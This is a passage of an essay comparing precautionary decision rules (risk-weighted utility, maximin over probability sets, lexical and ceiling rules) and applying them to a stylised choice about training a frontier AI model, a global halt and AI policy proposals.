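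The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, which the option guarantees. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements. The risky reserve is then worth 0.5² × 100, or 25, and Sheila should take the 49 birds.

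The table applies the same function to the four options that Peterson's principle ranked in a cycle. The catastrophe is valued at −1,000 and an excellent result at 100. For A, the sum is −1,000 + 0.95² × 1,000 + 0.2² × 100.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | −30 | −93.5 |
| B | 6% | −28 | −106.2 |
| C | 7% | −26 | −115.7 |
| D | 8% | −24 | −122.2 |

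Risk-weighting reverses the order by expected value and gives the same ranking as the lexical rule. Unlike the lexical rule, though, it lets a large enough benefit change the ranking. D overtakes A if an excellent result is worth more than about 205, compared with only about 83 under expected value. Risk-weighting also draws no sharp line between catastrophes and other outcomes, so one more patient in intensive care never has unlimited importance. Buchak adds that her approach satisfies the conditions Peterson used against precaution, provided that moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one always improves an option.

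As with the lexical rule, a critic could get the same ranking from expected-value reasoning by giving the catastrophe a lower value. This works for a single set of options but can fail across several choices. Suppose a drug has no effect on 89 per cent of people, makes 10 per cent exceptionally fit and kills 1 per cent. Death has a value of 0, ordinary health 10 and exceptional fitness 20. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², taking the drug is worth about 9.9, which is less than the 10 for ordinary health, so a healthy person should decline it.

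Now suppose that the people on whom the drug has no effect will soon die of something else whether or not they take it, and that nobody knows who they are. Declining the drug is now worth 0.11² × 10, or 0.12, and taking it is worth 0.1² × 20, or 0.2, so people should take it. Many people's preferences follow this pattern, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Expected-value reasoning can't reproduce it whatever values we give to death, health and fitness, because the fate of the 89 per cent is the same with or without the drug and cancels out. Buchak's theory therefore does more than lower the value of catastrophe in an expected-value calculation.

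### Refusing free information

The drug example also shows what the theory gives up. It violates independence, the axiom about mixing prospects that the lexical model kept.

Suppose a free test can tell a healthy person whether the drug would affect them. If it wouldn't, they have nothing to decide. If it would, they have a 10 in 11 chance of exceptional fitness and a 1 in 11 chance of death. Taking the drug is then worth about 16.5, compared with 10 for ordinary health, so they will take it. But before the test, planning to take the drug only if it would affect them gives them the same chances as taking it untested, which they have already rejected. They would therefore prefer not to have the test, and would even pay a little to avoid it.

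Expected-value reasoning never recommends refusing free information of this kind. A recommendation to refuse it is awkward for defenders of precaution, who usually want more research into possible dangers. Buchak holds that people should evaluate whole series of choices rather than each choice in isolation. The healthy person could take the test and resolve to decline the drug whatever the result. But if the result is positive, they will have to turn down a drug they now want.

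Risk-weighting also makes less difference when many choices are considered together. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with a certain $4. A cautious person may refuse one flip, but a long run of flips will almost certainly average close to $5 per flip, so nearly everyone should prefer the run to a certain $4 each time. A regulator who approves thousands of products with small, independent risks should likewise end up close to expected-value reasoning if she considers them together. A ceiling on total risk, by contrast, becomes harder to meet as approvals accumulate. Risk-weighting matters most for large decisions that nobody can repeat.

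### Whose attitude to risk?

Buchak gives the example of a choice between two climate policies. The chance of six degrees of warming is 5 per cent with unlimited emissions and 1 per cent with strict limits. For future people, that warming has a value of −10,000 under either policy. If it doesn't happen, they get 500 with unlimited emissions and 0 with strict limits. The expected values are −25 for unlimited emissions and −100 for strict limits, so maximising expected value favours unlimited emissions. With *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5, the risk-weighted values are about −764 and −248, which favours strict limits.

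However, someone who uses an exponent of 1.1 should still choose unlimited emissions. The recommendation changes at an exponent of about 1.2, and decision theory doesn't determine whether a person's exponent should be above or below that. For choices about people's own lives, Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable, but she rejects maximin as too extreme.

Buchak proposes a stricter rule for choosing on someone else's behalf. Unless people know the other person's attitude to risk, they should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If the back seatbelts in a shared car are broken, the driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late. Nobody knows how cautious future generations will be, so climate policy should protect them as though they were very cautious. As a rough limit, Buchak suggests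 giving the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much weight as the better half, though she calls her numbers "very speculative".

Pettigrew accepts part of this. He imagines a climber leading seven others roped to her. Three of the eight would rather turn back than risk a fall that would badly injure everyone, and he thinks she should turn back even though the majority would go on. But Buchak's rule would also require extreme caution on behalf of someone even if there were only a one in a million chance that they are not a risk-taker. Pettigrew would give cautious attitudes extra weight without making them decisive. Otherwise, he argues, no government could build a nuclear power station, since a reasonable person can be cautious enough to oppose one.

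His amendment is sensible, but it also requires officials to decide how much more weight to give the cautious members of the public. They already have to decide how bad each outcome is and how cautious the public is.

### The worst of several probabilities

Buchak's formula needs a probability for every outcome, and she leaves open how groups should decide when the probabilities are imprecise. Another family of rules starts with that problem. Maximin over a set of probabilities, which decision theorists call Γ-maximin, works in three steps:

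1. List every assessment of the probabilities that the evidence allows.
2. For each option, find its lowest expected value on any of these assessments.
3. Choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

If the chance of losing $1,980 is between 0.5 and 2 per cent, the lowest expected value of the gamble is −$39.60, so the rule recommends paying the $20. The rule also settles the case Sunstein left to judgement, in which a gamble offers a possible gain of 100 but carries a chance of between 1 and 30 per cent of losing 1,000. At 30 per cent, its expected value is −230, so the rule recommends declining it.

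Stewart points out that the rule connects two methods that look unrelated. It gives the same answer as expected-value reasoning when the evidence supports a single probability assessment, and it becomes ordinary maximin when the evidence excludes no assessment.

The rule doesn't always favour the option with the best-understood odds. Henry and Henry describe an investment that pays −110, −10, 10 or 110, and two scientific theories that assign different chances to these results. Its expected value is 4 on one theory and −4 on the other. A planner can instead choose a hedge that, on both theories, has an equal chance of paying −20 or 11. Henry and Henry call the hedge "intuitively" precautionary, but its expected value is −4.5 on both theories, so maximin over the two theories selects the investment. A planner who considered only options with settled odds would choose the hedge and get a lower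 expected value on either theory.

The verdict can depend on which probabilities are in the set, though. Suppose a project will either bring a gain of 10 or cause a loss of 1,000, and every expert puts the chance of the loss between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. The lowest expected value is 4.95, so the rule approves the project. If one more expert says 2 per cent, the lowest value falls to −10.2 and the rule rejects it, however many colleagues disagree. Stefánsson's untrustworthy Covid expert had the same effect on the lexical rule. Unlike the lexical rule, this one allows a larger benefit to compensate, and a gain of 25 would make the project acceptable again, but someone still has to decide whose estimates belong in the set.

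Stewart's own proposal is to limit the influence of pessimists by considering trade-offs first. His first step, taken from the philosopher Isaac Levi, is to keep only the options that have the highest expected value on at least one admissible probability assessment. He then chooses the remaining option with the highest minimum expected value. In this invented example, the chance that a threat is real lies between 20 and 80 per cent.

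| Policy | Value if there is no threat | Value if the threat is real | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Prepare fully | 10 | 100 | 28 |
| Prepare partly | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Maximin over the set chooses partial preparation. Stewart's rule eliminates that policy at the first step, because under every admissible probability at least one other policy has a higher expected value. It then chooses full preparation, since 28 is more than 20. This may surprise people who think of precaution as playing safe, because full preparation could be worth only 10, while partial preparation guarantees 40.

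Stewart's rule never recommends an option that expected-value reasoning would reject on every admissible probability. He suggests that this makes precaution acceptable to "broad-minded" supporters of expected utility. This is also a large concession to the critics, because the rule adds guidance only where expected-value reasoning is indeterminate. Among options A to D, whose probabilities are known, the rule selects D, the riskiest.

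Maximin over a set also violates independence, and philosophers have struggled to explain how people who follow such rules should make a series of decisions over time. Nehring (2016) grants that these difficulties can be "disconcerting" and suggests that, if it is rational to dislike unknown odds, they may be real and people may have to get used to them.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, compares two kinds of caution. Ambiguity-averse people who lack precise probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Risk-avoidant people give worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are precise. She argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it identifies the ethical facts that the principle's supporters should care about.

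The climate example supports her. If scientists established that the chance of extreme warming was exactly 5 per cent, aversion to ambiguity would no longer justify caution, and unlimited emissions would have the highest expected value, even though future people would stand to lose just as much as before. The drawback is that risk-avoidance has no special connection with incomplete science, which is what most precautionary texts are about.

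### Unforeseen outcomes

All these rules start from a list of possible outcomes, and the list may be incomplete. In 2013 the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin based an argument for precaution on this possibility. Suppose a regulator understands the consequences of one option well, but the consequences of another depend heavily on things nobody has thought of. If "most surprises are unpleasant", an analysis that covers only known risks will make the second option look better than it is.

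Dominitz and Manski (2026) turn this into a precise rule in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They add a final entry to the list of possible states of the world to stand for everything the list leaves out. They give each state a degree of membership, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how seriously to take it as a possibility. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1. Nobody can say how well each option would do in the unlisted state, so the decision-maker only sets bounds on how much better or worse one option could do than another in that state.

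Suppose a new technology is ahead of the safe option by 30 when each listed state is weighted by its degree of membership. The unlisted state, which stands for surprises, has a degree of 0.2, and in it the safe option would be better by between 200 and 1,000. Surprises then favour the safe option by at least 0.2 × 200, or 40, which is more than 30, so the safe option wins. If the lower bound were 100, surprises would favour the safe option by between 20 and 200, and the comparison would have no definite answer because 30 falls within that range.

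Their version of minimax regret uses the upper bound instead. Weighted regret in the unlisted state could reach 0.2 × 1,000, or 200. The rule therefore selects the safe option unless choosing it could cause a weighted regret of more than 200 in one of the listed states. They suggest that aggressive emissions cuts may be the safe option for the climate if warming might exceed every existing model's forecasts.

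Stefánsson remarked that nobody had a plausible and precise rule for incomplete lists. Dominitz and Manski at least supply a precise one, but it favours caution only if we assume that surprises will favour the safe option. A new technology may have unforeseen benefits, and a ban may have unforeseen harms. The arsenic limit might have had some if nobody had thought of the wells. The European Environment Agency's history of late warnings gives the assumption some support for industrial chemicals, though that history is selective.

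Someone who accepts the assumption can usually reach the same conclusion by expected value. Dominitz and Manski mention that the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proposed assigning a probability to unforeseen contingencies. A regulator who does that and expects most surprises to be bad will also value the new technology less. The argument therefore improves the list of outcomes without requiring a different way of weighing them. It contributes something distinctive for people who can set bounds on surprises but can't assign probabilities to them.

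### Hastening extinction

Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory to reach a conclusion that few defenders of precaution would welcome. He addresses longtermists, who think ensuring a long and good future for humanity should be a top priority. He considers a donor with a large sum of money who could give it to a fund that reduces the risk of extinction, give it to a foundation that works for a painless end to humanity, or leave things as they are.

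He measures each future by its total happiness minus its suffering. The table shows the probabilities if the donor does nothing.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Each donation changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities grow or shrink in proportion. Preventing extinction adds about a billion to the expected value, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, the happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the miserable future's weight rises to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future now has more weight than the happy one, so under this rule the donor should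 pay for the painless end to humanity.

An exponent of 1.5 is not extreme. Sheila would then prefer a guaranteed 36 new birds to an even chance of 100 or none, and Buchak uses a higher exponent, 2.5, for climate policy. Pettigrew doesn't endorse the conclusion. He thinks many people will treat it as a reason to reject the longtermist's way of measuring value, but he is undecided himself.

*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even a very risk-averse donor might do better to reduce future dangers directly than to prevent them by ending humanity. If the money could make the miserable future less likely without shortening the happy one, that would be better on either theory. This adds a better option, but if the donor has only Pettigrew's three, hastening extinction still ranks first. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* challenges the inference from future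 people's risk attitudes to a policy. Different choices lead to different numbers of people, and no known method of combining their interests handles this while respecting their risk attitudes in a plausible way.

The result also depends on treating extinction as roughly neutral and extreme misery as far worse. For someone who regards extinction as the worst outcome, risk-weighting strengthens the case for preventing it. Buchak's theory gives more weight to whichever outcomes rank lowest, without defining what counts as a catastrophe. Two equally cautious people can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to prevent extinction.

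### The price of precaution

In *The Price of Precaution*, Munthe (2015) treats the search for a decision rule as a mistake. He thinks failing to take precautions can be reckless, and so morally wrong, but taking them means losing benefits and creating new dangers. The task is to decide how much of that loss and danger to accept for the sake of precaution. He draws a scale from extreme precaution to a complete lack of it, with risk neutrality, where equal expected harms and benefits cancel out, in between. He regards anything less cautious than risk neutrality as irresponsible, and looks for the proper degree of precaution somewhere between risk neutrality and extreme precaution.

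One way to go beyond risk neutrality is to give a harm more moral weight than an equally large benefit. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, defends this by comparing two bets with equal chances of winning and losing. In one, people win or lose a modest sum. In the other, they double their possessions or lose everything. Munthe argues that a risk-neutral person should be indifferent to both bets, but that most of us would see an important difference between them.

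The example doesn't prove his point. Losing everything usually does much more harm than doubling one's possessions does good, so expected-value reasoning also rules out the second bet. Sheila's choice is a better illustration because every bird is worth the same to her.

Munthe also proposes that if some option gives everyone affected an acceptable mixture of risks and chances, the risks of other options become harder to justify. This resembles Gardiner's guaranteed minimum, but it comes in degrees, because an absolute ban on risking some outcome would rule out every option. He also treats postponing a decision to gather more information as an option with its own downsides. He suggests there may be something morally wrong with acting on poor information that one could have improved, even apart from the consequences.

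None of this determines how much a regulator should pay. Randall's principle has the same gap, since it calls for measures "beyond those recommended by ordinary risk management" without fixing how far beyond. Munthe can fairly reply that expected-value reasoning doesn't supply its own values either. But a regulator who has settled on those values can calculate how much to pay, whereas on Munthe's approach she must still decide how cautious to be.

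Whether Munthe has found a middle ground depends on how much precaution is proper. He allows, following Hansson, that people who demand more precaution may only be complaining that real decisions fall short of risk neutrality, for example because decision-makers are too optimistic about technology. If so, the critics are right that the principle is trivial, because following expected-value reasoning properly would be enough. If we should be more cautious than risk neutrality requires, governments should sometimes reject the policy with the highest expected value, as Buchak does in her climate example, and the charge of triviality fails.

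But the defender is then no longer relying on a principle about threats that science has yet to establish. Buchak's theory applies to birdwatching as well as climate change, even when everyone knows the odds. She calls it an "alternative to the Precautionary Principle". Clarke could accept it as a better form of cost-benefit analysis without changing his mind about precautionary principles. He would only have to give up the assumption that a proper weighing of risks must always maximise expected value.

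## One frontier AI decision under every version

A developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, can train a much stronger model now or spend a year on safety research first. Training now carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise the result is worth 100. Waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4 per cent but lowers the value of success to 80. A catastrophe is worth −1,000 either way. These numbers are only illustrative.

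### Train now or wait a year

Training has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. Waiting has an expected value of 0.96 × 80 − 0.04 × 1,000, or 36.8. Waiting reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 10 but the expected benefits by 18.2, so expected-value reasoning favours training.

The lexical rule favours waiting, because 4 per cent is less than 5. It would still do so if success were worth a million.

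Risk-weighted utility also narrowly favours waiting. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², training is worth −1,000 + 0.95² × 1,100, or −7.3, and waiting is worth −1,000 + 0.96² × 1,080, or −4.7. If successful training were worth 103 instead of 100, the rule would favour training. An exponent below about 1.75 would also favour training, so the 1.5 that Pettigrew used for extinction leads to the opposite choice from the 2.5 that Buchak used for climate policy.

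Gardiner's version gives no verdict, because it applies only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, and this developer has them. Even without them, maximin would rank the options equally, since both can end in the same catastrophe. This is a serious limitation for AI policy. An article in Lawfare recommends maximin for regulating AI, but a year of safety research only makes the worst case less likely, which doesn't affect a maximin ranking. Comparing the next-worst outcomes would break the tie, but it would favour training, whose next-worst outcome is 100 rather than 80.

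A 4.5 per cent ceiling on risk favours waiting, but a 1 per cent ceiling favours neither option, because both exceed it. The stricter ceiling therefore gives the developer less guidance, although a regulator who adopted it would presumably want more caution.

Under Peterson's version, the developer should wait if 1 percentage point is a sufficient difference in risk. If it isn't, the principle doesn't apply. Stewart suggests counting a difference as sufficient only if the safer option also has the higher minimum expected value across the admissible probability estimates. Here there is only one estimate, and waiting has the lower expected value, so the difference is not sufficient. On this definition, Peterson's principle can never require the option with the lower expected value when there is a single estimate.

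If the harm is catastrophe and the standard of evidence is a scientifically plausible mechanism, Steel's version rules out training. It also rules out waiting, because the developer will still train the model a year later and the same mechanism could cause the same catastrophe. Steel's procedure then requires a more demanding standard, but grades such as "some" and "strong" evidence are too coarse to distinguish a 4 per cent risk from a 5 per cent risk.

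A requirement to take precautions against any risk above 4.5 per cent would rule out training but not waiting. But if officials may choose a standard this precise, they can always set one between two unequal risks, so the less risky option will always be chosen. Steel's version would then be as extreme as the lexical one.

The weak version leaves the choice open. The lack of proof that training is dangerous can't justify training by itself, but this developer has a different reason to train, which is that 45 is more than 36.8.

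### How far apart the rules are

The size of the disagreement depends on how much waiting a year reduces the risk. The table keeps the risk of training now at 5 per cent and varies the risk after waiting.

| Risk after waiting | Expected value | Risk-weighted | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.2% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 3.2% to 4.1% | Train | Wait | Wait |
| 4.1% to 5% | Train | Train | Wait |
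| 5% or more | Train | Train | Train |

Under all three rules, then, the developer should wait if the research would cut the risk by about two-fifths. In some published scenarios the cut is at least that large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes its baseline from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed, and it falls to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In a milder case, the chance falls from 25 to 10 per cent. These are scenarios rather than estimates, but with benefits of 100 and 80 and a loss of 1,000, the slower path is better in both cases on expected value, on risk-weighted value and under the lexical rule. People who believe numbers like these can therefore justify slowing down on expected value alone, without a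 precautionary principle.

The value assigned to the catastrophe also matters. At −1,000, the catastrophe is only ten times as bad as a successful model is good. If it is worse than −1,820, expected value alone favours waiting, even if waiting lowers the risk by only one percentage point. At −10,000, expected-value reasoning favours waiting whenever that brings the risk below 4.8 per cent, and the risk-weighted rule does so below 4.9 per cent. The lexical threshold remains at 5 per cent, so the three rules almost agree.

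This helps the critics, because if "catastrophe" means human extinction, ten times the value of one model seems far too low, and a more realistic figure removes most of the disagreement. A defender can reply that the benefits may also be far larger than the example assumes. Multiplying both the value of success and the harm of catastrophe by ten returns the thresholds to exactly 3.2 and 4.1 per cent.

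### A second estimate

A second group of experts, whom the developer has no good reason to dismiss, puts the risk at 10 per cent for training and 6 per cent for waiting. On their figures, the expected value is −10 for training and 15.2 for waiting. Training is better on the first estimate and waiting on the second, so expected-value reasoning can't rank the two options until the developer decides how much to trust each group.

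Each option is best on one estimate, so both pass the first step of Stewart's rule. The second step selects waiting, because its lowest expected value is 15.2 and training's is −10. With only the first estimate, the rule selects training.

A developer who insists on a single probability could weight the two groups. Waiting then has the higher expected value if the second group gets a weight of more than about 25 per cent. So Stewart's rule gives a different answer only from the calculations of people who are fairly confident that the pessimists are wrong. For everyone else, it either gives the same answer as their calculation or provides an answer where they were unable to calculate one.

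The second estimate also affects the versions whose results were doubtful before. The difference in risk is now sufficient on Stewart's definition, so Peterson's principle favours waiting. The 4.5 per cent ceiling becomes harder to apply, because waiting stays within it on the first estimate but not on the second. The lexical and risk-weighted rules favour waiting on both estimates, so the developer can follow either rule without deciding which experts to believe.

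### A verified worldwide halt

Governments might have a third option that no single company has, which is to stop all such training everywhere and verify that it has stopped. In the example, this halt is worth 0 and carries no risk of catastrophe.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists what could go wrong with a proposed treaty against building superintelligence. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, humans could go extinct. If they wrongly sign, they lose the benefits of frontier AI and may also fall behind countries that stay out or cheat. The word "verified" is important because verification removes the risk of falling behind, though not the loss of benefits.

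With the original single estimate, maximin selects the halt because 0 is better than −1,000. The lexical rule also selects it, and so does the risk-weighted rule, since 0 is higher than −4.7 and −7.3. The 1 per cent ceiling, which selected nothing before, now selects the halt as the only option within the limit. Steel's version can also recommend the halt, because there is now a remedy with no plausible route to catastrophe.

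Expected-value reasoning still selects training, and so does Stewart's rule. But if both expert estimates are admissible, Stewart's rule selects waiting, because the halt is not the best option on either estimate. The halt would be best on at least one view only if there were a more pessimistic estimate, say 10 per cent for training and 8 per cent for waiting. Stewart's rule would then select the halt, because the halt's value can't fall below 0.

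Oddly, Peterson's principle gives no reason to prefer the halt. It applies only when every option carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe, and the halt carries no such risk. Any advocate of precaution would presumably extend the principle to cover a safe option.

Gardiner's version is harder to apply. Suppose the developer's probabilities are unreliable after all, as Gardiner's first condition requires, and the catastrophe is realistic and hardly acceptable. The dispute is then about his second condition, which requires people to care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Here, that means caring relatively little about the 100 that training could bring, compared with the 0 that the halt guarantees.

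If the gain really is worth 100, training has a higher expected value than the halt whenever the risk is below about 9 per cent. But as with Gardiner's delayed luxuries, someone who cares little about the gain should arguably give it a lower value, and if that value is 10, expected-value reasoning also rejects training. The two methods can still give different results if the risk might be anywhere between, say, 1 and 20 per cent. Expected-value reasoning then gives no answer even with a gain of 100, while Gardiner's version selects the halt, provided that people really do care little about a gain of that size.

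Whether to accept a risk of extinction in return for faster growth is partly an economic question. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculated the largest one-off risk a society should accept for AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds almost the same amount to well-being, the highest acceptable risk is 35 per cent. Economists express a faster decline as a higher coefficient of risk aversion. The highest acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent with a coefficient of 2 and 1.9 per cent with a coefficient of 3.

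This is because well-being then has an upper limit. With a coefficient of 2, the average American today has a well-being of 6 on Jones's figures, and the scale can't go above 7. Even infinite consumption would add only 1, while extinction would subtract 6, so the break-even risk would be 1 in 7 if the economy otherwise stood still. But ordinary growth would also bring people closer to 7, which on his assumptions halves the acceptable risk to 1 in 14, or about 7 per cent.

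This is close to Gardiner's second condition, because people who are already fairly well off have little to gain from enormous wealth. But Jones reaches his cautious conclusion with ordinary expected utility, so a defender who uses his model to show that the condition holds also shows that the precautionary principle isn't needed.

If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent with a coefficient of 2 and 26.5 per cent with a coefficient of 3. It rises because, in Jones's model, extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

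The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this point much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent. He leaves out future generations, whose loss is the main reason many people give for treating extinction as uniquely bad. But if he is even roughly right about the benefits, Gardiner's second condition clearly fails.

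Bostrom also denies that forgoing superintelligence is a safe baseline. About 170,000 people die every day, and humanity faces other threats to its existence that better AI might reduce. If the halt in the example carried even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe from other causes, maximin would again rank all three options equally. The halt's risk-weighted value would drop to −19.9, so the risk-weighted rule would again favour waiting, as it would at any risk above about 0.23 per cent. Only the lexical rule would still favour the halt, and it would do so at any risk below 4 per cent.

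### A rival who won't wait

In the last variation there is no halt, and a less careful rival will train a similar model if the developer waits. Waiting now carries a 6 per cent risk, while training still carries 5 per cent. Training is safer and more beneficial, so the lexical and risk-weighted rules now recommend it, as expected-value reasoning does. If 1 percentage point is a sufficient difference, Peterson's principle now requires training too.

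The rules work correctly here. They favour whatever makes catastrophe less likely, which in this case means going first. The danger is that this result depends crucially on the developer's own estimate of how careless its rival is, and a company that wants to train anyway has an obvious reason to set that estimate high.

Two developers might each believe this about the other. Each thinks the risk is 4 per cent if both wait, 5 per cent if it goes first and 6 per cent if the other does. Under the lexical or the risk-weighted rule, each should wait if it is confident that the other will, and train if it isn't. Under expected-value reasoning, each should train in either case, since training has an expected value of 45 and waiting has at most 36.8. A reliable agreement to wait would therefore change what two precautionary developers do, but expected-value maximisers would have no reason to sign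 it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar situation between countries. In its model, whether a country pauses depends on how the harm from a catastrophe compares with the expected gain from racing, and on how far ahead the country is. In one case, both countries prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that if it pauses, the other will take advantage by racing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, removing the contest between companies closes most of the gap between racing and coordinating. The contest in the invented example similarly raises the risk of waiting from 4 to 6 per cent.

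### The verdicts side by side

In this table, "none" means that the version doesn't choose between the available options. The column for the halt uses the original single estimate.

| Version | Original case | Two estimates | Halt available | Rival goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Train | None | Train | Train |
| Weak | None | None | None | None |
| Gardiner | None | None | Halt, if his conditions hold | None |
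| Peterson, if 1 point is sufficient | Wait | Wait | Rules out training only | Train |
| Ceiling of 4.5% | Wait | Depends on the estimate | Rules out training only | None |
| Ceiling of 1% | None | None | Halt | None |
| Steel, with coarse grades of evidence | None | None | Halt | None |
| Lexical | Wait | Wait | Halt | Train |
| Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Wait | Wait | Halt | Train |
| Stewart's rule | Train | Wait | Train | Train |

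In the original case, the versions differ on whether 18.2 in expected benefits can make up for 1 percentage point of risk. The lexical rule never allows this trade, while the risk-weighted rule allows it but requires a larger benefit in return. The ceiling and Peterson's version rule it out only if someone has set the relevant threshold in the right place beforehand.

Gardiner's and Steel's versions give no verdict for a different reason. They sort options by their worst outcome or by a broad grade of evidence, and training and waiting come out the same on both measures. These versions become useful when one option is clearly safe, which is why the halt changes their verdicts so much. But a regulator who can choose only among partial safety measures will usually be in a situation more like the original case.

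The lexical and risk-weighted rules give the same verdict in every column, although they treat benefits very differently. They would disagree if the numbers changed slightly, for example if the benefit were 103 instead of 100 or if the halt carried a slight risk. The risk-weighted rule is more reasonable, but in this example a developer could reverse its verdict by being a little more optimistic about the product.

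### Published models of the choice

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of rival precautionary rules applied to AI development. The closest models all use some form of expected utility and vary the values or the risks rather than the decision rule.

In Jones's simpler model, a society can run AI that brings 10 per cent growth a year at a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, and must choose when to stop. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, it should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the total risk has reached 33 per cent. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, it should not start, even with logarithmic well-being. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner would give up a substantial share of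 consumption to avoid even a very small long-run risk of extinction, especially if the planner gives more weight to the future.

Bostrom comes closer to comparing attitudes to risk. Some of his planners value every year of life equally. For others, extra years count for less as lives get longer, which makes them more cautious about gambling with the years they have. The cautious planners tend to wait longer but accept only somewhat less risk at launch. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then, before deploying it fully, pause for a few months or years while safety research on the finished system is most productive.

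Changing the values in these models often moves the risk threshold more than changing the decision rule does in the invented example. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk falls from 35 to 1.9 per cent when the value of extra consumption declines faster. In the invented example, replacing expected-value reasoning with the lexical rule, the most extreme version here, raises the risk at which the developer should wait only from 3.2 to 5 per cent. The two comparisons measure different things, but they suggest that people who argue about precaution in AI may disagree more about what is at stake than about how to decide.

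*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several methods for choosing between deployment, delay and further safeguards, including cost-benefit analysis and robust decision making, which tests each option against many possible futures. It describes their suitability for frontier AI as "largely untested", so companies and regulators have little evidence about which method works.

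Outside AI, Dominitz and Manski compare expected welfare, minimax regret and maximin in general terms. One of their tests is that giving more weight to a state of the world should never count against an option that would be best in that state. Their weighted forms of expected welfare and minimax regret always pass, but weighted maximin often fails.

In the AI example, a single situation can reverse the answer minimax regret gives. If every situation in which waiting leads to catastrophe is also one in which training does, the developer's maximum regret from waiting is the 20 it gave up. Its regret from training can reach 1,080, so the rule selects waiting. But if there is one situation in which only waiting leads to catastrophe, perhaps because a rival trains its system first, the regret from waiting can reach 1,100 and the rule selects training. Dominitz and Manski's weights reduce the problem.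 If the developer gives that situation a weight of 0.5, the regret counts as 550, and the rule selects waiting again.

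## AI policies defended as precaution

Three recent proposals would delay the most advanced AI, one by a few months, another probably by decades, and a third until scientists agree that it is safe. Supporters seldom name the decision rule they use, but the text of each proposal and the reasons they give for it usually show whether it depends on precaution or should also persuade someone who calculates expected value.

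### A ban until scientists agree

The shortest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The total number of signatories has since passed 71,000.

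The signatories' concerns range from people losing their economic role and their freedoms to human extinction, but they don't estimate how likely any of this is. The ban doesn't depend on such estimates because it reverses the burden of proof. Developers could not proceed until scientists broadly agreed that doing so was safe, which makes the ban a strong version of the precautionary principle.

Such agreement could take a very long time, as the experience of chemical regulators suggests, since they have found it very hard to establish that a substance is harmless. If most AI researchers came to put the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent, but a respected minority still said 5 per cent, the ban would continue for lack of consensus, however large the benefits of superintelligence. Someone reasoning by expected value would have to weigh both estimates against those benefits, and might lift the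 ban.

Scientists don't agree that banning superintelligence would be safe either. Someone might break the ban in secret, or humanity might die of something that superintelligence could have prevented. If the signatories required a consensus that each option was safe before recommending it, they could recommend neither building nor banning. They can reply that governments could lift a ban later, whereas extinction is permanent. That is a good reply, but it relies on option value, which expected-value reasoning already takes into account.

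The demand for public support isn't precautionary, because even if researchers proved that superintelligence was harmless, the public could refuse it to keep their jobs. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64 per cent agreement with the Statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. An expected-value analysis could count those preferences, but it would not give the public a veto.

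### A treaty with no end date

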